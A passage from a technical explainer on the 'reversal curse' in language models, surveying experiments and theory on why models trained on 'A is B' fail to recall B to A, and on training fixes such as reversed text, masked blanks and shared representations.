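All the models scored above 80% when the instructions put the question first, and below 7% when they put the answer first. Even the 7% probably reflects guessing, because an answer about a book, for example, fits few of the questions. The gap appeared even though the models had seen a thousand demonstrations of how to follow such instructions and the relation was clearly reversible.

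### Two different probabilities

A more mathematical objection is that a language model learns conditional probabilities, and the probability of B given A does not fix the probability of A given B. The two are related by Bayes' theorem:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A) \, P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

In the invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used, 100,000 people come from 200 cities, or about 500 people per city. If Anya Forger was born in Princeton, a model that has learned this perfectly should give Princeton a probability of 1 when asked about Anya. Asked to name someone born in Princeton, it should give Anya a probability of only

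$$\frac{1 \times 1/100{,}000}{1/200} = \frac{1}{500}.$$

So a model may know the biographies fully and still fail to name her. This is a fair criticism of some reverse questions, but it doesn't apply to the invented celebrities. Each question about them, forward or reverse, has one right answer, which appeared in the training text. With 30 equally common people and one description each, the same calculation gives $1 \times (1/30) / (1/30) = 1$.

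The objection makes the failure less mysterious. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) points out that the probability of two items together is the same whichever comes first in the calculation, but a model trained on only one order is not guaranteed to follow this rule. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) finds the same asymmetry in linear regression, the statistical method of fitting a straight line to data. Suppose two quantities, $x$ and $y$, have an average of zero, the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. The best prediction of $y$ is then $0.5x$. Rearranging this equation gives $x = 2y$, but the best prediction of $x$ is $0.5y$. Nobody expects a line fitted in one direction to give good answers in the other, but people did expect, perhaps without good reason, that a large language model would learn the fact behind a sentence as well as the order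 of its words.

### Evidence from original training

All these results come from fine-tuning on small sets of facts, which may be an unusual way to learn. One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that a model already "knows" it has never heard of Daphne Barrington, and that a little fine-tuning has to overcome this. They predicted that order would matter less, or perhaps not at all, if the facts were part of a strong model's original training.

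Two other groups had independently found the same effect in original training. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. An influence function approximates how adding one more text to the training data would change the probability of a given answer, without retraining the model.

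For the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the answer "George Washington", the most influential texts consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test this more carefully, they wrote their own texts about a fictional country, whose first president had the name Zorald Pfaff:

| Training text | Influence on the answer "Zorald Pfaff" |
|---|---|
| The office, then the name, in various wordings | Consistently high |
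| The office without the name | Near zero |
| The name, then the office | Much lower |
| The name without the office | About the same as the name followed by the office |

The last two rows show that a sentence beginning with Pfaff's name still had some influence, but it had just as much after the researchers deleted everything about the presidency, so it had only made the name itself more likely. This agrees with the finding that GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

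Grosse and colleagues found a similar effect in translation. When the model had to translate English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly gave an English passage followed by its Mandarin version. They report that swapping the two reduced a text's influence at least tenfold. In the example they print, the drop was smaller, from 0.116 to 0.030, though a text with only the Mandarin scored 0.020, nearly as much as the swapped text.

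The estimates describe how a finished model responds to small changes in its weights. Grosse and colleagues note that a model might learn to generalize across word orders through larger changes during training, which influence functions wouldn't detect. The models are also private, so others can't repeat the analysis on them.

Allen-Zhu and Li avoided both problems by training models from scratch, in a further part of *Physics of Language Models*. Their biographies always began with the person's name. After training, they gave the model some or all of the other facts and asked for the name. In the easiest version, the question included all six facts from the biography, and the model had to produce only a first name. As before, they tested it on people who were not in its practice questions.

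Accuracy on reverse questions was close to zero, even with five differently worded biographies per person, sentences in random order, and questions mixed into the original training. These measures had greatly improved forward recall. Using fifty times as many people and models more than five times as large made no difference either. Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name after some of the other facts. This is consistent with *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), which later found that reverse recall requires training the model to predict the item that the reverse question asks for.

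Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies repeated the full name at the start of every sentence, so Anya's name came both before and after her date of birth. In the LessWrong discussion, Berglund and colleagues had assumed that the reversal curse would not apply to such text because it contains both orders. Models trained on these biographies still showed the curse. This is probably because the name is already in the context by the second sentence, so the model can copy it instead of linking it to the date. If so, a model learns to recall A from B only if training requires it to, and it isn't enough for B to come before A somewhere in a document.

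These experiments largely settle the objection about fine-tuning, at least for the models of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that generative language models cannot perform this kind of search unless the training data contains the reversed facts. That conclusion is broader than their evidence, because they tested only one family of artificial biographies and a limited range of training methods.

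### Celebrities and their parents

None of this shows how often the problem arises with real facts, which the training data may state in both orders. Berglund and colleagues tested this with questions about celebrities and their parents, such as Tom Cruise and his mother. They asked GPT-4 to name the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb. It named 79% of the parents correctly, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each of these parents, and it named the celebrity in 33% of cases.

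The 33% is generous because it counts a success if any of ten attempts named the celebrity. GPT-4 was given ten attempts because it might correctly name a sibling instead. The paper also reports 28%, which is probably the average for a single attempt.

The 79% is a share of all the parents, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs for which GPT-4 had just named the parent. Its forward score on those pairs was therefore 100%. Choosing pairs this way biases the comparison against the reverse question, because a few of the forward answers may have been lucky. However, luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 67 points.

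There are other reasons to be careful with this experiment:

- OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, and a celebrity's mother often is one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the original Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.
- The wording of the prompt matters. The instructions told GPT-4 that it could answer "I don't know", and Berglund and colleagues accept that a slightly different prompt might have produced higher scores.
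- Names are ambiguous. "Tom Cruise" almost always means the actor, but a parent may share a name with many people or go by several names. Berglund and colleagues later agreed that Cruise was a poor example because different sources give his mother different names.
- Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained. The researchers suspect that it usually mentioned the celebrity before the parent, but they could not check.

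The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 recalled these facts much better in one direction, but weaker evidence about why. Berglund and colleagues describe it as tentative.

Allen-Zhu and Li found similar gaps in GPT-4 with other material, and they too treat the results as illustrations because GPT-4's training data is unknown. GPT-4 produced a celebrity's date of birth 99% of the time when given the name, occupation and birthplace from Wikipedia, but it produced the name only 42% of the time when given the date of birth, birthplace and occupation. When given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it supplied the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. It filled in the last character of a four-character Chinese idiom 90.6% of the time, but the first only 17.6% of the time.

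The novel and the idioms test whether a model can recite a text, so they are better evidence about string associations than about facts. The celebrity questions test factual recall more directly, although a date, a city and an occupation may not always identify one person. The reverse score on these questions was well above zero, as we would expect if the training text stated some of the facts in both orders.

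GPT-4 could sometimes get around the reversal curse by writing out intermediate steps. A participant in the LessWrong discussion reported that it usually found Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if the prompt suggested listing famous celebrities and their mothers. Allen-Zhu and Li describe how GPT-4 found the Bible verse before a given one: it wrote down the verse's number, subtracted one and recited the verse with the new number. It could do this because Bible texts on the internet print the numbers both before and after the verses. In both cases, GPT-4 had the information but needed to replace the reverse question with forward ones and write their answers into its context.

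### Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question also puts the missing item into the context, without requiring the model to write anything first. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used such questions to examine whether a model that can't produce a name has no link between the name and the description, or has one that it can't use to generate the answer.

They fine-tuned six chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on the same invented celebrities as before. They then asked open questions and questions with four options, where random guessing would score 25%. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

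| Order in the training text | The question gives | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Name | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name, then description | Description | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description, then name | Name | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description, then name | Description | 86.1 | 31.4 |

The model showed the reversal curse on the open questions. In the multiple-choice test, however, it could match a description to the right name if the training text had put the name first, even though it could almost never produce that name unaided. When the training text had put the description first, the model could usually say who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but it did little better than guessing when it had to choose the composer from four names. The other models showed the same pattern, including two with 70 billion weights.

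Lin and colleagues attribute both results to a tendency to start recall from names. Given four names and a description, the model starts from each name to retrieve what it learned in training. This works if the name came before the description in the training text. If the description came first, the model retrieves nothing useful from the names, and it doesn't start from the description, which would have led it to the answer.

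To test this, Lin and colleagues asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Even when the question gave a description and asked for a name, the fact began with a name in 70.5% to 97.4% of cases. One model wrongly wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him instead of Uriah Hawthorne. Sentences about people usually begin with a name, so this pattern is fairly weak evidence about how the model reaches its answer. The researchers also measured how strongly attention to different words affected the choice. In the middle and later layers, names mattered much more than descriptions, wherever they appeared in the question.

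They take the success on name-first facts to show that models can understand that the name and the description refer to the same person. A weaker reading fits the results equally well. Because the options supply the name, the model can recall forward from each one and pick the name whose description matches. This requires only an association from name to description, not the reverse.

The results are evidence against the explanation that a model learns only which words occur together. The names and descriptions appeared side by side in both kinds of text, so such a model should have done about equally well on both.

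More training did not remove the tendency. Lin and colleagues increased the number of passes through the description-first text from 3 to 20, but scores on the multiple-choice questions stayed near 25%. They also added practice questions about a separate group of invented people. The models improved on new questions about that group but still did no better than guessing on questions about everyone else.

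## Why recall runs one way, and what training fixes change

Training on "A is B" rewards a model only for producing B after A, so one-way recall is roughly what we should expect. It is harder to explain why a model with billions of weights doesn't also learn the reverse, and what changes inside it when a different kind of training lets it answer reverse questions.

### One training step

The simplest language model is a table of scores, with a row for each current token and a column for each possible next token. Softmax converts each row into probabilities. Suppose the training text contains token $j$ straight after token $i$. A training step of size $\eta$ then changes the scores in row $i$ by

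$$\Delta s_{ij} = \eta\,\bigl(1 - P(j \mid i)\bigr), \qquad \Delta s_{ik} = -\eta\,P(k \mid i) \quad \text{for every other token } k,$$

and leaves all the other rows alone. With four tokens, all scores at zero and $\eta = 1$, one step on the text "A B" raises B's score after A by 0.75 and lowers the other three scores in that row by 0.25. The probability of B after A goes from 25% to 48%. The probability of A after B depends on a different row, so it stays at 25% however often we repeat the step.

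In a real model, different tokens share the same weights, so a training step on "A B" might also change what the model predicts after B. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved for two simple models that this side effect is too weak to teach the reverse. In the first model, every token has a fixed random vector, and the score of $y$ after $x$ is $x^{\top}\Theta y$, where $\Theta$ is the weight matrix. The training text has many pairs in both orders, which gives the model a chance to learn that the relation is reversible, and one pair in a single order. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the error on the training text can become arbitrarily small while the error on the missing reverse stays large. This is because high-dimensional random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the model comes close to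 having a separate row of weights for each token.

The second model is a one-layer transformer that reads three-token sentences made up of a name, a relation and another name. Its probability for a trained answer approaches 1, but its probability for the missing reverse answer never rises above $1/M$, where $M$ is the vocabulary size. The proof relies on strong simplifications, namely that every name is one token, the relevant weights start at zero, and the last token can't attend to itself. Zhu and colleagues therefore also trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. Averaged over ten runs, its reverse predictions for the 60 pairs were no better than random guesses.

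The same reasoning applies to chains of facts. Training on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" doesn't raise the score of C after A, which may partly explain why models do poorly on two-step questions unless they write out the middle step.

A training rule that treated both orders alike would remove the asymmetry, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it might also teach a model "tall is John" from the sentence "John is tall".

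### Running the lookup backwards

The table of scores makes it look as if the reverse fact is simply absent from the weights. It can also be present and out of reach, as the two-fact memory from earlier shows. That memory stored Paris under France's key $(1, 0)$ and Tokyo under Japan's key $(0, 1)$. To ask which country has Paris as its capital, we give the original, unedited matrix the vector for Paris:

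$$W \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.28 \\ 0.96 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This isn't France's key. It is $0.6\,v_1 + 0.8\,v_2$, a blend of Paris and Tokyo, because the multiplication compares the input with the stored keys, and the vector for Paris isn't one of them. If we first transpose the matrix, swapping its rows and columns, the same input gives

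$$W^{\top} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is exactly France's key. Transposing exchanges the roles of keys and values, so the multiplication now compares the input with the stored values. The four numbers in $W$ therefore contain everything needed to answer the reverse question.

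A transformer can't use them that way because its forward pass, the computation that leads from the input to the next token, multiplies by $W$ but never by its transpose. Training does use transposed matrices to work out corrections for earlier layers, but the model can't use that calculation when it answers a question. A model could in principle have a second matrix that does the job of the transpose, but training on text in one order doesn't directly favor learning one.

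The clean answer also depends on the values being perpendicular. If the vectors for Paris and Tokyo overlapped, the transpose would return a blend of France and Japan. A real MLP layer also applies the function $f$ between its two matrices, which makes it even harder to run backwards. So we can't use the example to work out how much reverse information a real model's weights contain, but it does show that a failure to recall a fact in reverse doesn't prove the information is missing.

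### Training on reordered text

If a model learns only the order it trains on, an obvious remedy is to train it on more orders. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* had already attributed the problem partly to the training objective, and *The Factorization Curse* extends that argument from two items to whole texts. A text with $D$ tokens has $D!$ possible orders (six for three tokens), and ordinary training fits only the left-to-right one.

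Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, added a reversed copy of every training text. Reversing word by word turns "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary is mother Cruise's Tom". The mother now comes first, but both names are scrambled. In a test with made-up names, a model trained this way correctly answered 95.8% of new reverse questions when the names had two words, 16.9% when they had three and 2.0% when they had five. Keeping each name intact and reversing everything around it gave 100% at every length. Cutting the text at random points and reversing the order of the pieces also gave 100%, provided the pieces could be as long as the names.

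Researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on facts about invented celebrities. After ordinary training, it correctly answered 0% of reverse questions about facts with the name first and 4% about facts with the description first. Adding copies of the text cut into random pieces, with the pieces in reverse order, raised these scores to 99% and 70%. Reversing the order of all the words except those within names gave 89.7% and 6%. The second score was probably low because those questions ask for a whole description, which this method scrambles.

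Like forward text, reversed text can attach a fact to the wrong cue. On the invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used, the better kinds of reversal raised recall of a person's full name from zero to about 99% when the question gave all six facts, but recall stayed at zero when the question gave only the date of birth. The name comes after all the other facts in the reversed text, so the model links it to all of them together.

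The gains were much smaller for real facts. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights from scratch, either on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text or on 1 trillion tokens in both directions. Given a celebrity's parent and ten attempts, the ordinary model named the celebrity in 3.9% of cases, and the best reverse-trained model did so in 10.4%. The reverse-trained models did slightly worse on standard tests, averaging between 47.6% and 48.8%, compared with 49.4% for the ordinary model, which had seen twice as much distinct text.

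Training on reversed text can also teach a model falsehoods. "Alice is the parent of Bob", reversed with the names intact, reads rather like "Bob is the parent of Alice". In a test in *The Factorization Curse*, a model trained on such text gave the wrong relation in 44% of cases. Putting markers around the reversed passages eliminated the errors.

### Filling in blanks

Another way to train on other orders is to hide some of the words and have the model restore them from the text on both sides. BERT learned this way, with a fixed share of about 15% of the tokens hidden. The researchers behind *The Factorization Curse* compared this method with a version in which the hidden share varies at random between none and all of the text. Their simplest test used pairs of made-up items. These are the results, in percent:

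| Training | Forward questions | Reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 100 | 0 |
| Left to right, with copies reversed token by token | 100 | 0 |
| Blanks, fixed share | 21 | 22 |
| Blanks, varying share | 100 | 100 |

Hiding a small, fixed share of the text during training rarely hides all of a long name, so part of the answer usually stays visible. A model trained only with most of the text visible also does badly when it has to write from very little.

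When the share of blanks varied during training, a model could name 68% of 10,000 invented people from their dates of birth alone, compared with none after ordinary training. This method probably succeeded where reversed biographies had failed because any selection of facts can serve as the cue. The model learned these answers long after it had mastered the forward ones. Most of the advantage disappeared on real Wikipedia passages. Small models answered 7.9% of reverse questions correctly after training with blanks, compared with 4.3% after left-to-right training. On forward questions, the models trained with blanks did worse, scoring 11% compared with 14%.

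Diffusion language models also train with a varying share of blanks. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduced the 8-billion-weight model LLaDA, reports a test on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems. LLaDA supplied the next line 48.8% of the time and the previous line 42.4%. GPT-4o scored 82.7% and 34.3%, and the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 scored 75.9% and 38.0%. LLaDA's small gap comes mostly from its weaker forward recall, since it beat Qwen by only 4.4 points on previous lines. The test also measures recitation more than factual knowledge.

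*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a considerably better diffusion model and still lists reversal as one of the approach's strengths. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* cites recent studies that found reversal failures in diffusion models too. Proposed explanations include broken-up names and lopsided training data.

It isn't obvious why blanks should help with a fact that the text always states in one order. From the sentence "A is B", a model can practice filling in "___ is B". The reverse question is "B is ___". It has the same clue and the same answer, but the clue is now on the other side of the blank. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explained the transfer in a model with one layer. There, the clue B adds

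$$\alpha \, Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of the answer A. The number $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly B supports A wherever the two words stand, and $\alpha$ is the attention that the blank pays to B. Practice on "___ is B" increases $Y_{A,B}$, and the reverse question can reuse it, provided that attention still finds B on the other side.

Jeon and colleagues trained such models on one order only. The models answered between 34% and 56% of reverse questions, depending on text length, while left-to-right models answered none. Reverse accuracy also depended heavily on how a model represents word positions. For texts of ten tokens, it was 11.5% when the position was mixed into the word's own vector, which stops $Y_{A,B}$ from being the same everywhere, and 99.8% with a method that only adjusts attention according to distance. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in small models. The evidence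 for LLaDA is less direct. Fine-tuning it on one order steadily raised the probability of the right reverse answer, but that probability stayed below the forward one.

In this account, the model uses the same stored number for both word orders, but a different one for each direction of recall. Recalling B from A depends on $Y_{B,A}$, which the model trains when B is the blank. A model like this stores two directed associations, and filling in blanks lets it learn both from one sentence.

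### Statements that say nothing new

Ma and colleagues kept left-to-right training and the original order of the facts, but added statements such as "The name of Bob is Bob". They call these statements an identity bridge because they link each name to itself. The statements help, which is surprising because they contain no information about who is married to whom.

The explanation starts with a theorem about a one-layer transformer that learns facts leading from names in group A to names in group B. Its weights form four blocks, one for each combination of input group and output group. After training on these forward facts alone, the block from B to A gives every name in A the same score, so when the model is given a name from B, it can only guess among the names in A.

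The proof depends on a tendency of gradient descent, the usual training procedure. When many weight matrices would fit the training data, it tends, under the theorem's assumptions, toward one with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that favors matrices with a simple structure. A version with only one pair of names shows the effect:

$$\begin{pmatrix} p & x \\ 1 & q \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns stand for the inputs A and B, and the rows for the outputs A and B. The 1 is the trained link from A to B, and $x$ is the reverse link. If the training data require nothing else, the norm is smallest when $p$, $q$ and $x$ are all zero. Statements that link each name to itself fix $p$ and $q$ at 1. The nuclear norm of a two-by-two matrix is the square root of its sum of squares plus twice the absolute value of its determinant. For $x = 0$ this is $\sqrt{3 + 2} \approx 2.24$, and for $x = 1$ it is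 $\sqrt{4 + 0} = 2$. The matrix with the reverse link is now the smaller one, so training tends to fill the link in. (In the full model, a vector for the relation then decides between A and B as the answer.)

The theorem relies on simplifying assumptions: the model attends equally to the name and the relation, each name has its own vector perpendicular to the others, and the vector for "wife" is exactly the negative of the one for "husband". Because of the last assumption, the model doesn't have to learn that the two relations are opposites.

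Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a real model, a Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, on 100 invented couples. It learned no reverse facts from plain statements like "The name of Alice is Alice". When they replaced these with statements like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times, reverse accuracy rose from zero to about 50%. With these changes, the model could treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" as two descriptions with the same name, Bob, and apply what it had learned about the wife of one to the other. A test with parents and children gave a similar result.

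Some failures remained, partly because the new statements also taught the model to repeat whatever name it had just read, so it answered that Bob's wife is Bob. It learned this shortcut within a few training steps, long before it learned any reverse facts. Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers to about 50% for two-token names such as Sophia and 10% for three-token names such as Catalina. Changing weight decay, a training setting that limits the size of the weights, reduced accuracy from 55% to as little as 12%.

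A left-to-right model can learn to reverse facts that it has seen in only one order, at least with short names and carefully prepared training text. This contradicts the widespread view, which Zhu and colleagues' proofs seemed to support, that such a model needs to see every fact in both orders. But the model in the theorem still stores the reverse link in a separate block of weights.

### Paris as a subject and Paris as an answer

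*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) traces the reversal curse to how models represent things. The binding problem, a term from cognitive science, is the question of how a brain or an artificial network combines scattered information about one thing. A language model represents Paris in at least two places. When a question is about Paris, the lower layers build a vector for the city from the tokens of its name. When Paris is the answer, the upper layers build a vector that makes those tokens likely. Nothing forces the two vectors to match, so what a model learns about Paris as an answer may not help when the question is about Paris.

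The two-fact memory shows why a match would help. Its matrix $W$ happens to be a rotation that turns each country's vector into the vector of its capital. Suppose a model has seen France and Japan in both orders and has learned a second matrix, equal to $W^{\top}$, for getting from a capital to its country. It then trains on Italy's capital in the forward direction only. If Italy has the vector $(-1, 0)$, then $W$ turns it into $(-0.6, -0.8)$, and the model can fit the new fact by moving Rome's vector there without changing either matrix. The reverse question now works as well:

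$$W^{\top} \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here the two vectors hold the fact and the matrices hold only general rules. This representation would be direction-neutral, but it works only if the model uses the same vector for Rome as a subject and as an answer.

Wang and Sun first tested a setting in which every entity and relation had its own trainable vector instead of an ordinary name. The models saw facts about one group of entities in both directions, and facts about another group in only one. Ordinary transformers with ordinary training then did well on the missing reverse questions, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure scores a right answer as 1 if the model ranks it first and 0.5 if it ranks it second. These figures are the best from any point in a very long training run, so they show that the models could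 learn to answer the reverse questions, but not that they would do so reliably.

This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who also gave each name a single token. But their proof for the transformer treats the link between each pair of tokens as a separate weight, so it leaves out anything a model could gain by changing a shared vector. Their 24-layer model also had only 140 pairs from which to learn that the relation is reversible, while Wang and Sun's models had at least 2,500 entities and six pairs of relations.

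The success vanished when Wang and Sun gave the entities names of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Every standard transformer they tried now scored 0.0% on reverse questions. They suspect that mismatched vectors are only one cause. The other is that learning about one entity disturbs what the model has learned about others with similar names. If two names activate the neurons of an MLP layer in the patterns $\alpha$ and $\beta$, a training step changes the first entity's vector by

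$$\Delta a = -\eta \left( \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 g_a + (\alpha \cdot \beta) \, g_b \right),$$

where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients for the two entities. When $\alpha$ has length one and $\alpha \cdot \beta$ is 0.5, the first entity also receives half of the correction meant for the second. This is the same interference that limited the number of facts in the lookup.

To make the vectors match, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which a model predicts a representation of what comes next instead of the words. The lower part of the model turns a name into a vector. The upper part predicts the vector that the lower part produces for the answer, so each entity has the same representation as input and as answer. This made reverse recall possible, but accuracy was lower in deeper models and fell as more entities shared a name, to nearly zero in some models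 when 20 entities shared each token.

Making the model wider helped a little. Replacing part of it with a memory layer that in effect gives every name its own vector helped much more, but the same layer did not help ordinary transformers. This is good evidence that the mismatch is the first obstacle and that interference matters only once the mismatch is gone.

Reverse recall also helped with tasks other than reverse questions. A model that learns that X is 5, Y is 3 and Z is their sum has to get from the value 8 back to Z before it can use Z in another calculation. A model using JEPA and memory layers, trained on thousands of such statements, solved chains of additions better than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a strong model, did with all the statements in its context.

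Wang and Sun acknowledge that someone has to tell their model where in the text its concepts are, that the memory layer assumes every name belongs to exactly one thing, and that the layer would handle synonyms badly. Their work shows that shared representations can make reversal learnable, but it is weaker evidence that the lack of them causes the failure in large language models, whose internal vectors they did not examine.

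### One stored item or two

A model that answers in both directions might store each fact once or store it separately for each direction. To find out which, Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internals of models that had learned to reverse facts through fill-in-the-blank training.

They used two kinds of training. In one, a model that reads in both directions restored the hidden words, as BERT does. The other was a recipe for left-to-right models from Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*. Each example shows a text with blanks and then the complete text, and the model learns to write the complete version. For tests in ordinary language, Coda-Forno and colleagues used a BERT model with 340 million weights and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion. For a test with abstract symbols, they trained small models from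 scratch. The training text gave many facts in both directions but the test facts in only one, and ordinary left-to-right training scored close to zero on reverse questions about them. Training with blanks gave these results, in percent:

| Test | Restoring blanks | Blanks, then complete text | Blanks, but never for the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of invented animals and objects | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
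| Fictional celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

A reverse question asks for the source, the item that comes first in the training text. When the researchers never hid the source, reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three tests, even though the models still read the source and the target together in every example. So the benefit came from having to predict the source, and seeing the text on both sides was not enough.

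A further experiment supports the same point about forward recall. In the abstract test, Coda-Forno and colleagues hid the source and the relation but never the target, and the model used the target to work out the other items. When they asked for the target, the model scored 0%, even though the question followed the original order.

The models that succeeded had learned more than the simplest kind of string association, which merely links two words. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model with only that link should complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". The models never did this, and produced the source only where it correctly completed the sentence.

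To find out how the models stored the facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared MLP activity at the answer's position for 20 facts. If a fact and its reverse shared a representation, their activity patterns should have been more alike than those of unrelated facts. The patterns were far apart, and in the BERT model, a fact's pattern differed from its reverse's about as much as from an unrelated fact's.

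Two distant patterns could still be connected in a regular way, such as by a fixed step from any fact to its reverse. To test this, the researchers subtracted the pattern for each reverse fact from the pattern for its forward version, and trained a linear classifier to tell these differences from the differences between a fact and some other fact. In the Gemma model, the classifier couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. In the BERT model, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training probably create a separate entry for each direction.

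That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence is thin. The models are small by current standards, and a linear classifier can miss a more complicated connection, as the researchers acknowledge. They also measured activity at the position of the answer, where a model is about to produce Copperton in one case and Andoria in the other. We'd expect different activity there even if both answers came from the same stored item. A shared item might be detectable earlier, at the name in the question, or in the weights themselves. The results aren't entirely consistent either, since the distances suggest that the Gemma model groups facts by subject more strongly than the BERT model does, while the classifier suggests the opposite.

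The theoretical work gives limited support to the idea of two entries. Jeon and colleagues' model has separate numbers for the two directions, and the model that Ma and colleagues analyzed has separate blocks. But both models essentially consist of links from one token to another, so they couldn't represent the two directions any other way.

Wang and Sun's results are the best evidence that another arrangement is possible. Their models answered reverse questions without practice at predicting that source from that target, so such practice isn't necessary for every transformer. Ma and colleagues' model didn't have it either, although it did practice giving Alice's name in answer to questions about a wife. Wang and Sun showed that sharing a representation of each entity helps, but not that their models store each fact only once. A model could have one vector each for Rome and Italy and still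 need a separate link in each direction.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different models. The practical fixes for language models seem to work by adding a second directed association, while a direction-neutral representation has so far looked plausible only in models with a specially designed input or architecture. A more decisive experiment would be to change a fact in the forward direction only, in a model that can answer in both directions, and check whether the reverse answer also changes. If it did, the two directions would have to share something. As with ROME, an unchanged reverse answer would mean little unless the edit had removed the old fact instead of overriding it.

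## Reverse recall in recent models, people and animals

Most of the failures described so far come from old models or from models trained on invented facts. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 more recent models on real facts that were probably in their original training data. The newest were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which now have successors. Nearly all 13 models still did worse on reverse questions, but the gap was much smaller than in the experiments with invented celebrities.

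### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The band appears before the bassist on the page, so a forward question asks for the bassist and a reverse question for the band.

They tested encoding by giving each model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. The model had to continue the passage or answer a forward question about it. Each model did each task eight times, and a fact counted as encoded if more than half of the graded responses to either task were correct.

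GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them under the strict standard, which requires correct answers to two forward and two reverse questions. With thinking, they failed on 11% to 12%. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion. But the share that a model had encoded but couldn't recall without thinking rose to as much as 40%.

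"Encoded" is a modest claim here, because a model can pass the test with only a string association. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite biographies but couldn't answer most questions about them. The 95% to 98% therefore shows that the model can produce the answer when given the right passage, but not that it has attached the fact to the band or the bassist.

Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the questions ran forward and 74% when they ran in reverse. All of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse.

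These figures probably understate the effect of word order. The direction of each fact comes from a single Wikipedia page, and other texts may state the same fact the other way round. Some reverse questions also contain an extra clue. For example, many films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question asking for one of them also names its director.

Looking only at encoded facts could bias the comparison in the other direction, because both encoding tasks ask for the same item as the forward question. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all the facts, and reverse questions were still substantially harder. The gap also remained when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people.

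### Recognizing an answer

When the models could choose from four options, reverse questions were easier than forward ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure to recall it.

That doesn't follow, because the answer options change the task. One question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three people from Friends Again, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that can recall a band's bassist from the band's name, but not the reverse, could try each of the four names and pick the one that leads to Paterson. It wouldn't have to write out any steps, because the early MLP layers may already have added information about the bassist to the vector for "Love and Money".

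This explanation could even account for reverse questions being easier. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model can only look facts up forwards, that each lookup works 70% of the time, and that the model guesses among whatever options remain. A forward question allows one lookup, from the band in the question. The model is right 70% of the time, plus a quarter of the remaining 30%:

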